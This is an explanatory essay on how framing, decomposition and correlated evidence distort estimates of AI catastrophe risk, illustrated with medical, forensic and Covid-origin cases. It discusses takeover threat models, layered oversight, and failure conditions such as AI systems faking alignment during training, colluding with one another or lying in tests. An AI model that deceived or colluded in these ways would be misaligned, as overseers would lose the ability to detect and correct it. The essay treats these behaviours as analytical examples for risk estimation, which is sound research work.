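A disjunction seems more likely when someone lists its parts. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. In their theory, the judged probability of a claim H against its alternative A is

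s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s, the "support", is the strength of the evidence that a person brings to mind for each description. Replacing a broad description with a list of specific possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support.

Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" has a support of 8, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 20%. If listing takeovers, engineered pandemics and AI-assisted wars raises the first number to 3, the probability rises to 27%. If listing ways that things could turn out well instead raises the second number to 12, the probability falls to 14%. With both lists, it returns to 20%.

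Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put "none of the above" at 50%. The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They gave a total of 69% to those three conditions and "none of the above", although these cover the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

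In another of their experiments, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which ranged from death in the hospital to survival for over ten years. The patient could have only one of these outcomes, but the average estimates added up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the published frequencies. Adding separate probability estimates for several AI catastrophes could overstate the total risk in the same way.

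### Why a story and a list of conditions move people in opposite directions

Suppose someone reads a detailed story in which a company loses control of an AI system and the system gradually takes over. They put the chance of such a takeover at 20%. The next day, having learned nothing new about AI, they divide the story into six conditions, give each a probability of 60%, and multiply to get 4.7%.

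The story raises the estimate because each event seems to explain the next. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are, and that the higher conditional probability raises their estimate of the combination. A chain requires an explicit estimate of this conditional probability, so it makes proper use of a judgment that would otherwise mislead.

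The list of conditions lowers the estimate partly because the product of six middling probabilities is small. The author also has to consider how each condition might fail. This resembles unpacking the alternative to catastrophe, although the experiments above tested lists of possible outcomes, not lists of necessary conditions. A list of ways that catastrophe could happen ("or") tends to raise p(doom), while a list of things it requires ("and") tends to lower it, even though the two lists can look much the same.

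### Whether decomposition improves estimates

The two methods give different answers, but that doesn't show which is more accurate. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested this in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, using questions with known answers, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half of the 151 students answered directly. The rest estimated parts of the answer, such as the population, the share of people who smoked and the number of cigarettes they smoked a day. The estimates built from parts were less accurate in only one of 13 comparisons. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those built from parts.

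MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found a narrower benefit. They ran experiments with 280 people and ten quantities, and measured how many times too high or too low the answers were. The table shows the typical error for five of the quantities:

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 times | 1.9 times |
| World wheat production | 46 times | 6.9 times |
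| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 times | 11 times |
| US bank failures in one year | 10 times | 20 times |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 times | 47 times |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement for the large quantities as roughly 20-fold. They got this figure by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing them instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

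They recommend decomposition when a quantity is both extreme and very uncertain, and when its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The errors in the parts also shouldn't all be in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. In a five-stage chain where each probability is 20% too low, the product is about a third of the correct value. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

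An estimate of AI risk meets these conditions only in part. It is very uncertain, but a probability of 5% or 30% is easier to grasp than four billion bushels of wheat. Some parts of the estimate may also be no easier to judge than the whole. The students had some idea of how many people smoke, but nobody has experience of containing an AI system that can out-plan governments.

Forecasting research also gives some support for decomposition, but under different conditions. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites experiments in which people made better forecasts after separating past data into a trend and a seasonal pattern. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to look for sixty patterns of reasoning, including breaking a question into parts, in more than 55,000 explanations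 from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. A score based on all the patterns correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. These correlations don't isolate the effect of decomposition, and better forecasters may simply be more likely to explain their reasoning this way.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) tested decomposition more directly, but with AI forecasters. One AI agent divided a question into as many as five smaller ones, and other agents answered these without seeing the original question. The first agent then made a final forecast after seeing their answers. This significantly improved accuracy. But the agent could weigh the answers as it liked, whereas someone who multiplies a chain of probabilities has to accept the product.

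*Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, is the closest work on AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about AI causing human extinction by 2100, and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change these people's minds. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts. On average, the new questions that would resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. "Informative" means how much the forecasters expected an answer to change their estimate of extinction, so the result doesn't show whether that estimate was accurate.

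None of these studies scored the accuracy of a long chain of conditional probabilities about an unprecedented event. They support breaking up a question to find out what matters, but they give little reason to trust the product of the separate probabilities over a direct estimate.

### Asking the question in both directions

Since the form of the question affects the answer, an author should estimate the risk once from the conditions for catastrophe and once from the conditions for safety. The invented chain from the earlier sections gave a 6% chance that, by 2070, AI systems hold power that humans cannot take back. For the same outcome to be avoided, the following must all be true:

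- no system from a leading company takes such power against its developers' wishes (85%);
- given that, no system from any other developer does so (80%);
- given both, nobody deliberately hands AI such power (85%).

Multiplying these gives a 58% chance of safety, and so a 42% chance of catastrophe. This is higher than the original 6% partly because the original chain doesn't cover deliberate handovers. Without the third condition, the chance of safety is 68% and the chance of catastrophe is 32%. The two lists then describe the same event, and the remaining gap of 26 percentage points roughly measures how much the framing affects the author's answer.

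The lists should be about equally detailed, and each condition for safety must be necessary. Otherwise the second list will overstate the danger, just as optional stages in the first understate it. The lists are best given to different people, or to the same person at different times, because someone who remembers the first answer can easily adjust the second to match.

Asking only for the opposite probability is a weaker test. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students how likely a patient was to survive a hospital stay and another how likely the patient was to die, the average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. Other experiments have found larger discrepancies, and Idson, Krantz and colleagues report totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. But the medical students' answers show that estimates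 for two opposite outcomes can add up to about 100% when neither question includes a list.

A small gap doesn't show that the estimate is right, since a mistaken belief about AI can affect both lists equally. If the gap is large, as between 6% and 32%, averaging the two to get 19% would hide the problem. The author should look for conditions that conflict, such as a 25% chance in one list that people fail to contain power-seeking systems and an 85% chance in the other that no leading company loses control. They should then compare the two and decide which number they believe. If the gap remains, they should publish both figures.

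## Checking for missing routes and for safeguards that fail together

The invented chain gave a lower risk than the list of safety conditions partly because it left out deliberate handovers of power to AI. When there are other routes to the outcome, a chain's product is only a lower bound on the outcome's probability, provided the chain's own numbers are right. In estimates that start from safeguards, leaving out a safeguard makes catastrophe look too likely, while treating safeguards as independent when they tend to fail together makes it look too unlikely.

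### Adding routes without counting the overlap twice

If two routes can't both happen, their probabilities add. If they can, adding them counts the futures that contain both routes twice, so the overlap has to come off:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Bentham's Bulldog, for example, put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% and the risk from misuse at 8%. If both numbers refer to the same kind of catastrophe, the combined risk is at most 10.6% (no overlap) and at least 8% (misalignment causes a catastrophe only in futures where misuse does too). The overlap hardly matters here because both numbers are small. It matters a great deal for five routes with a probability of 20% each:

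| How the five routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| They always happen together | 20% |
| They are independent | 67% |
| No two of them can happen together | 100% |

The middle figure is one minus the chance of avoiding all five routes (1 − 0.8⁵). In general, the chance that at least one route occurs lies between the chance of the most likely route and the sum of the chances of all the routes.

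A shared cause usually moves the combined probability toward the lower end of its range, because the routes then tend to occur in the same futures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes misaligned AI, misuse, organizational failures and competition between developers, and warns that these are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. For example, competition can weaken safeguards, and misuse can involve AI systems that act on their own.

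Making one route to disaster less likely can also make another more likely. A blog post, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), points out that limiting powerful models to governments and trusted companies may reduce some risks but make it easier for a few people to seize power. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world restricts access. If it does, there is a 40% chance of a power grab, and if it doesn't, there is a 40% chance of catastrophic misuse. Each disaster then has a probability of 20%. Because only one of them can happen in this example, the chance of either is 40%, slightly more than the 36% it would be if they were independent.

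An author can avoid estimating overlaps by putting the routes in order and counting, for each one, only the futures that no earlier route covers:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B and not A) + P(C and neither A nor B)

The previous section's safety conditions already have this form. There is a 15% chance that a leading company's system takes power. If none does (85%), there is a 20% chance that another developer's system does, which adds 17 percentage points. If that doesn't happen either (68%), there is a 15% chance that someone deliberately hands power to AI, which adds 10 points. The total is 42%, the same as before.

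### Soares's argument that there are many ways to fail

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posting as So8res (2022), argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that AI catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning any one of many failures could be enough to cause it. Soares puts the chance of ruin from misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in our lifetimes" at over 90%, not counting misuse.

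The post lists well over a dozen things that must go right, in three groups. The first group is about the state of the world. There must be some way to use early AGI to prevent a disaster, and a leading organization must know about it, accept it and have enough time to carry it out. The second group is technical. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without an AGI to study. The third group is about the organization, which must tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under heavy pressure and avoid leaking its technology.

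A long list of requirements for survival can inflate an estimate, as can Harms's century of yearly stages. If each of fifteen independent requirements has a 90% chance of being met, the chance of ruin is 79%. Ten independent dangers, each given a modest-sounding 10% chance, make it 65%, and twenty make it 88%.

Soares anticipates this objection, calling it the "dual" of the multiple-stage fallacy, and accepts that the requirements are correlated, because a civilization competent enough to solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the others. So however many problems Soares lists, the chance of survival can't fall much below the chance that humanity is far more competent than it looks. Soares thinks this chance is small, and cites the US government's response to COVID, which included banning private tests.

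An invented example shows how much the risk estimate depends on this judgment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, and that it has a 98% chance of meeting each of fifteen requirements if it is competent and a 50% chance if it isn't. Treating the requirements as independent would give a survival chance of about 0.01%. The correct figure is 7.4%, nearly all of it from the case where humanity is competent. The risk is still 93%, close to Soares's figure, but it falls to 63% if the chance of competence is 50%. The number of requirements matters much less, so someone who disagrees with Soares should argue about humanity's competence rather than the length of the list.

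They could also ask whether every requirement is necessary. Soares concedes that some trade off against each other, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. A commenter, RAB, adds that the model leaves out the possibilities that people will make a huge effort to avert disaster after a warning and that AI will progress slowly. Soares had earlier said it was wishful thinking to hope that a warning would wake people up, given what happened with COVID.

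Another commenter, titotal, objected that the argument assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human scientific ability is weak compared with what is possible. Bensinger's example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed some 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a second disjunctive argument on this point. It argues that AI could have many advantages over humans in science and engineering, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of these would be enough for it to quickly outperform humans. These advantages may not be independent either. If new technology depends mainly on slow experiments and factories, that would limit an AI whether its advantage was speed or mathematical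 ability.

### The survival-stories model

Soares asks what humanity needs in order to survive. Cappelen and colleagues ask instead what could save it. Their "survival stories" are four layers of protection, and they give reasons to doubt each:

| Layer | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, with a great deal of money and talent behind it |
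| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into such AI | Each country and company gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | AI and humans compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Every safety method has weak points, and small risks add up over thousands of years |

They use the Swiss cheese model, a common picture of accident prevention. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens only when something passes through a hole in every layer. Destruction therefore requires all four to fail, and its probability is the product of four numbers, each conditional on the failure of the layers before it. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people:

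| Person | Chance that each layer succeeds, in the order above | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5–25% chance of success, and report a p(doom) between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because the model has four layers (0.75⁴). Five layers would give 24%.

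Cappelen and colleagues conclude that p(doom) is significant, "for example at least 5%". If someone gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance, that leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, and p(doom) is below 5% only if alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working. Anyone who accepts the 80% figure and thinks the risk is negligible therefore has to defend a high chance of success, but the calculation doesn't rule out a chance above 75%.

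The formula doesn't assume independence, because each number is conditional on the earlier failures. But someone could still choose the numbers as if the failures were independent. Cappelen and colleagues describe the difficulties facing the four stories as "structurally independent" but later acknowledge that those facing alignment and oversight overlap. For example, if AI systems are in conflict with humanity, they are harder both to align and to control.

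### Relations between the layers

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, calculates how p(doom) can change when one layer depends on another. People may well use aligned AI to watch other AI. Suppose such methods account for half of the chance that oversight succeeds. If alignment fails, they are unavailable, so that chance falls from 50% to 25%. The moderate optimist's p(doom) then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. This is a 50% increase, though Grossi gives it as roughly 33%. If aligned AI instead accounts for a third of the chance that oversight succeeds and research bans for another third, only the last third remains once both have failed, and p(doom) is 10.4%.

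The calculation relies on dividing probability equally among options one knows nothing about, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. It also doesn't show that 6.25% is wrong for everyone. The original 50% was supposed to assume that alignment had failed, and an author who did assume this has nothing to correct. Grossi's example is more useful as a warning that the 50% may come from picturing methods that would no longer be available.

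Trying one layer of safety can also weaken another. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an early accident leads people to push for a ban, and funding for AI research dries up. AI becomes powerful anyway, largely by improving itself, and people's methods of controlling it are out of date. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety technology makes a ban less likely. In 2030, the technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. An author estimating the chance of oversight "given that no ban worked" should therefore consider whether people tried for a ban and failed, or never tried.

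### Survival stories that the model leaves out

The survival-stories model may leave out ways to survive, which is the opposite weakness to that of a chain of stages. For this reason, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that the model gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Dung's main example is a "multipolar" future in which many superhuman AI systems exist and none can take over because the others would stop it. This could be so even if humans were not overseeing anything and many of the systems were misaligned.

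Cappelen and colleagues had counted this as a limiting case of oversight. Dung replies that stretching a category to include a scenario doesn't help if the author never considered that scenario when choosing the category's probability. Adding a catch-all story called "anything else" doesn't help either, because nobody can estimate its probability without some idea of what it contains.

In a response published in December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept multipolar survival as a fifth story. If it has a 30% chance after the other four fail, the moderate optimist's p(doom) falls from 6.25% to 4.4%. They agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete,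 but the friend is unlikely to stay away for an unlisted reason. This seems too optimistic for AI, because people have seen guests miss parties many times and know the usual reasons, but nobody has seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI.

Grossi shows that giving a catch-all for unknown safeguards a 50% chance of success halves the moderate optimist's p(doom) to 3.1%. If the catch-all contained four separate safeguards, each with a 50% chance, p(doom) would be 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we can't sensibly give p(doom) a number or even a range, except conditional on some value for the catch-all. But p(doom) falls to 0.39% only if the four unknown safeguards are independent of one another and of the known ones. If the four succeed or fail together but are independent of the known ones, p(doom) stays at 3.1%.

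The upper bound also assumes that humanity is safe whenever a layer holds. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions this in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Widespread use of fairly weak AI could gradually make economies, governments and armies fragile, until a shock brought them down. A technical plateau would not prevent this. Vredenburgh compares it to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single bank causing it. Vredenburgh also thinks a future in which people survive with terribly low wellbeing should count as an existential catastrophe.

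Cappelen and colleagues answer that if relatively weak AI drove humanity extinct over hundreds of years, it was powerful enough to count as powerful AI, so there was no technical plateau. This keeps the upper bound true by definition, but fewer scenarios then count as a plateau. Someone who gave a plateau a 50% chance while thinking only of superintelligence would have to lower that number. At 40%, the moderate optimist's p(doom) rises to 7.5%. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI race could lead to nuclear war before anyone builds powerful AI, which their model does not cover.

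### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

If four layers each fail half the time, the chance that all four fail can be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how they are related. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is correct if they are independent. Now suppose, as in the earlier two-world example, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each layer fails 90% of the time in the hard world and 10% of the time in the easy one, so its overall failure rate is still 50%. The chance that all four fail is

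0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 32.8%

This is five times the independent figure. In the survival-stories model, the conditional chances of failure are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, not 50% each time.

A shared cause of failure also changes how much another safeguard reduces the risk. If the layers were independent, adding a fifth that fails half the time would halve the risk. In the two-world example, a fifth layer of the same kind as the others reduces it only from 32.8% to 29.5%. A layer that fails half the time in both worlds would reduce it to 16.4%, even though its overall failure rate is the same.

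Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether existing and proposed alignment techniques share weaknesses. They begin with a simple calculation. If each of ten techniques fails 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. They then take seven techniques and ask which of these seven conditions could make each one fail:

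- developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of safety, such as weaker performance;
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps;
- AI systems pretend to be aligned from early in their training;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behavior in many other areas;
- checking a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it;
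- AI systems apply what they learned in alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train AI, and they have almost all the same weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model rates the answers, following written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Two other techniques work quite differently. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

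The table counts the conditions that Dung and Mai mark as a problem for both members of a pair:

| Pair of techniques | Shared failure conditions, out of seven |
|---|---|
| RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization | 6 |
| RLHF and RLAIF | 5 |
| RLHF and debate | 4 |
| RLHF and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |

The last pair share only one condition, dangerous behavior in new situations. This condition affects every technique except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the first three techniques is risky, and that researchers should often choose a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They think debate and representation engineering might work well together, but note that nobody yet knows whether debate works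 in practice.

They call the analysis "highly exploratory", and it shouldn't be turned directly into probabilities. A mark means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques that share six conditions could still be nearly independent if all six are very unlikely. Some marks are also doubtful. In iterated amplification, for example, people divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems and train stronger ones on the results. The summary table shows no problem with deception or collusion for this technique, but the text says it may be prone to both.

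There is some measured evidence from software that AI systems fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The paper also cites a finding that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Coding mistakes are not alignment failures, but these results are a reason not to treat a second AI model as an independent check on the first.

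### Counting every future once

Lists of causes overlap, but every possible future either contains the outcome or doesn't. An author can therefore count each route once by sorting futures:

1. State the outcome and the date.
2. List the routes to the outcome in a fixed order, followed by the ways of avoiding it.
3. Put each future in the first row that describes it, even if later rows describe it too.
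4. Keep a last row for futures that fit none of the descriptions.
5. Choose probabilities that add up to 100%.

Here is an invented example for the outcome used earlier, that by 2070 AI systems hold power that humans cannot take back:

| First description that fits | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes such power against its developers' wishes | 6% |
| People deliberately hand AI such power | 4% |
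| People gradually come to depend on AI so much that they can't take power back | 3% |
| Humans keep power because nobody builds AI that can out-plan human institutions | 38% |
| Humans keep power because such AI doesn't seek it | 30% |
| Humans keep power because they contain AI that seeks it | 12% |
| None of these | 7% |

If the author thinks deliberate handovers have a 5% probability and that a fifth of those futures also contain a takeover, the second row gets 4%. The third row covers cases like Vredenburgh's, where fairly weak AI is enough. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate existential outcomes that involve a specified catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual loss of human control. They point out that leaving out the second group amounts to assuming its probability is zero.

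The first three rows add up to 13%, which is the lower bound. The 7% in the last row could include either outcome, so adding it gives an upper bound of 20%. This follows Dung's proposal to combine arguments for catastrophe with stories of survival, and it shows the 7% separately instead of including it in another row. Dung adds that each bound can be used to check the other. If the author had separately estimated the three ways of keeping power at a total of 90%, the upper bound would be 10%, below the lower bound of 13%, and at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

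If one fact affects several rows, the author can average over possible worlds as before. For example, a takeover might have a probability of 11% if alignment is hard and 1% if it is easy. If the two cases are equally likely, the first row is 6%. The author can average the other rows in the same way and doesn't need to correct for overlap, because no future appears in more than one row.

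## Checking whether the pieces of evidence are independent

A shared cause can also distort an estimate that starts with a probability and updates it for each finding in turn. Multiplying separately judged Bayes factors is generally right only if the findings are conditionally independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Findings about AI often don't meet this condition, because a small number of research groups test the same few models in similar ways.

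### Independence under both hypotheses

Suppose someone finds a coin that is either fair or bent. If it is bent, its chance of landing heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. One head is no evidence of whether the coin is bent, because either kind is as likely to land heads as tails on the first flip. But if the coin is bent, a first head suggests that it favors heads, which raises the chance of a second.

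| Flip | Chance of heads if bent, given earlier heads | Chance of heads if fair | Bayes factor for "bent" | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 |

After ten heads in a row, the product is 93. Someone who judged each head separately would multiply ten factors of 1 and conclude that the heads were no evidence either way. Multiplying separate factors works if we know the coin's exact bias, because the flips are then independent. We know the bias of a fair coin, but "bent" covers many possible biases, so the flips of a "bent" coin are not independent.

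For two findings, E₁ and E₂, the correct calculation is

joint Bayes factor = [P(E₁ given the claim) / P(E₁ given its negation)] × [P(E₂ given E₁ and the claim) / P(E₂ given E₁ and its negation)]

The medical test from the first section shows why both halves of the condition matter. One person in five is sick, and the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. Suppose a patient gets two positive results.

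| How the two results are related | Both positive if sick | Both positive if healthy | Joint Bayes factor | Chance of sickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in both groups | 81% | 9% | 9 | 69% |
| Always agree in the healthy only | 81% | 30% | 2.7 | 40% |
| Always agree in the sick only | 90% | 9% | 10 | 71% |
| Always agree in both groups | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |

The two tests might always agree in healthy patients because a harmless substance in some people's blood sets off both. The second positive then slightly lowers the chance of sickness, from 43% to 40%, because a healthy patient with one positive is certain to get another, whereas a sick patient has only a 90% chance. Agreement among sick patients makes much less difference in this example, and it strengthens the evidence a little.

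An author should therefore look hardest for anything that could produce all the findings if the claim were false. If there is a 10% chance that a single shared error would produce every finding when the claim is false, the joint Bayes factor can't be more than 10, however many findings there are.

### Five findings that each triple the odds

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 5%, and five findings support it, each with a Bayes factor of 3. If the findings are independent, their joint Bayes factor is 3⁵, or 243, and the probability rises to 93%.

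A simple model shows how much dependence reduces this. In it, each finding is a score that tends to be higher if the claim is true. The scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread whether the claim is true or false, and every finding is equally strong. Any two scores have a correlation of r if the claim is true, and the same correlation if it is false.

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance, a measure of random error, by n. If the scores are correlated, their errors partly repeat one another, and averaging divides the variance only by

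effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of findings is the number of independent findings that would provide as much evidence as the n findings. In the example, the joint Bayes factor is 3 raised to the power of that number.

| Correlation r | Effective number of findings | Joint Bayes factor | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 243 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 51 | 73% |
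| 0.2 | 2.8 | 21 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 14% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 lowers the probability by 20 percentage points. Adding more findings of the same kind also stops helping fairly soon. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent findings never exceeds 2, so a thousand findings would raise the probability only to 32%. If an author enters the same item twice, the two entries have a correlation of 1.

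Nobody can measure r for a handful of findings about AI, so the formula is mainly useful for seeing how much a conclusion depends on r.

Dependence can also make evidence stronger. If r is −0.1, an error in one finding tends to come with an opposite error in another, so the errors partly cancel. Five findings are then worth 8.3 independent ones, and the probability is 99.8%. Positive correlation can also help when the findings differ in strength. Suppose a model lies in 40% of test conversations, and researchers repeat the test with the reason to lie removed. The second result may not be evidence about the model's motives by itself, but it shows how many of the lies come from confusing wording that both tests share. If the model now lies in only 1% of conversations, the original 40% becomes much stronger evidence.

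### Experiments on correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating reports that share a source as if each were new information. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, measured it in a laboratory experiment in Bonn. They asked participants, mostly students, to guess how many items an imaginary container held, and paid them more for closer guesses. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. Another saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D.

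Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the other three from the averages. The participants knew how the averages worked and had to calculate some examples correctly before starting.

In one task the true number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The group with the averages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those gives 9.88, because A's estimate gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median guesses were 8 in the group with independent estimates and 9.1 in the group with overlapping ones.

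These experiments had 234 participants, and guesses differed significantly in the expected direction in nine of the ten tasks. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (fully correcting for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it). In the main experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with independent ones. Most people scored near 0 or near 1. Ignoring the overlap reduced earnings by about €2.70 a person, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

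Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but hardly changed the median score, which was 0.65. People seem to have trouble noticing the overlap and seeing what to do about it. When Enke and Zimmermann used only two computers and one average, the neglect disappeared, although in that version the average was the right answer. When they kept two computers but sent more messages based on them, the neglect returned, even though the arithmetic was no harder. In another version, each person did some tasks with independent messages and some with overlapping ones, and was told which was which. This reduced the average score by 0.25.

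The bias may differ in size when people judge a claim about AI instead of guessing a quantity. But the participants had an easier task than someone estimating p(doom), because they knew exactly how their messages overlapped. The version that drew attention to the overlap suggests the simple precaution of writing down what each finding depends on before giving any of them a Bayes factor.

### The Sally Clark case

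In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about a year apart. The pediatrician Roy Meadow testified about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), a baby's sudden death that remains unexplained after a full investigation. He put the chance of one such death in a family like Clark's at 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two.

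The Royal Statistical Society (2001) publicly called this calculation invalid. Squaring would be right only if SIDS deaths were independent within families, and nobody at the trial had shown that they were. Unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely.

The statement also warned against reading 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental, as some newspapers had. Two murders in one family are also very rare, so the jury needed to compare the two explanations. The statistician Philip Dawid made this point in *Sally Clark Appeal*, which he wrote for her appeal, by squaring the rate of infant murder in the same careless way. The result was about 1 in 2.2 billion, which by the trial's logic would have ruled out murder.

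Estimates of how strong the dependence is vary. In *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007), the philosopher Neven Sesardic accused the Society of making a medical judgment without medical evidence. Several SIDS researchers had found no increased risk for later children, and parents who have lost one baby may take extra care with the next. Sesardic thought a second death was very unlikely to be more than four times as probable as a first. A fourfold increase would make the figure about 1 in 18 million. The mathematician Ray Hill put the increase at five to ten times, according to a document from Australia's Folbigg Inquiry. That would make the figure between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 7 million.

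Sesardic also argued that the dependence is greater if the deaths were murders. A parent who kills a child without being caught will still live with the next one, so a second murder is far more likely than a first. The Society was right that squaring the probability needs a justification. Sesardic was right that an author has to examine the dependence under both explanations, because correcting for it under only one can leave the comparison as wrong as before.

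The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that might have pointed to a natural cause for one of the deaths. The court added that the statistical evidence would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal.

### The origin of Covid

Multiplying many factors can also give people extreme confidence in opposite conclusions. In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, the economist Andrew Levin (2025) compared a laboratory accident in Wuhan with infection from a wild mammal. He multiplied four Bayes factors (2.3, 20, 27 and 12) to get 14,900 to 1 in favor of the accident.

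The factors of 27 and 12 both concern where early cases occurred. One is for people with no known link to a market that sold wild animals, and the other is for the market's vendors. Levin describes each as conditional on an outbreak in Wuhan, but multiplying them is justified only if one is also conditional on the other pattern of cases. If the vendors' cases added no evidence once the other cases were known, the total would be about 1,240 to 1.

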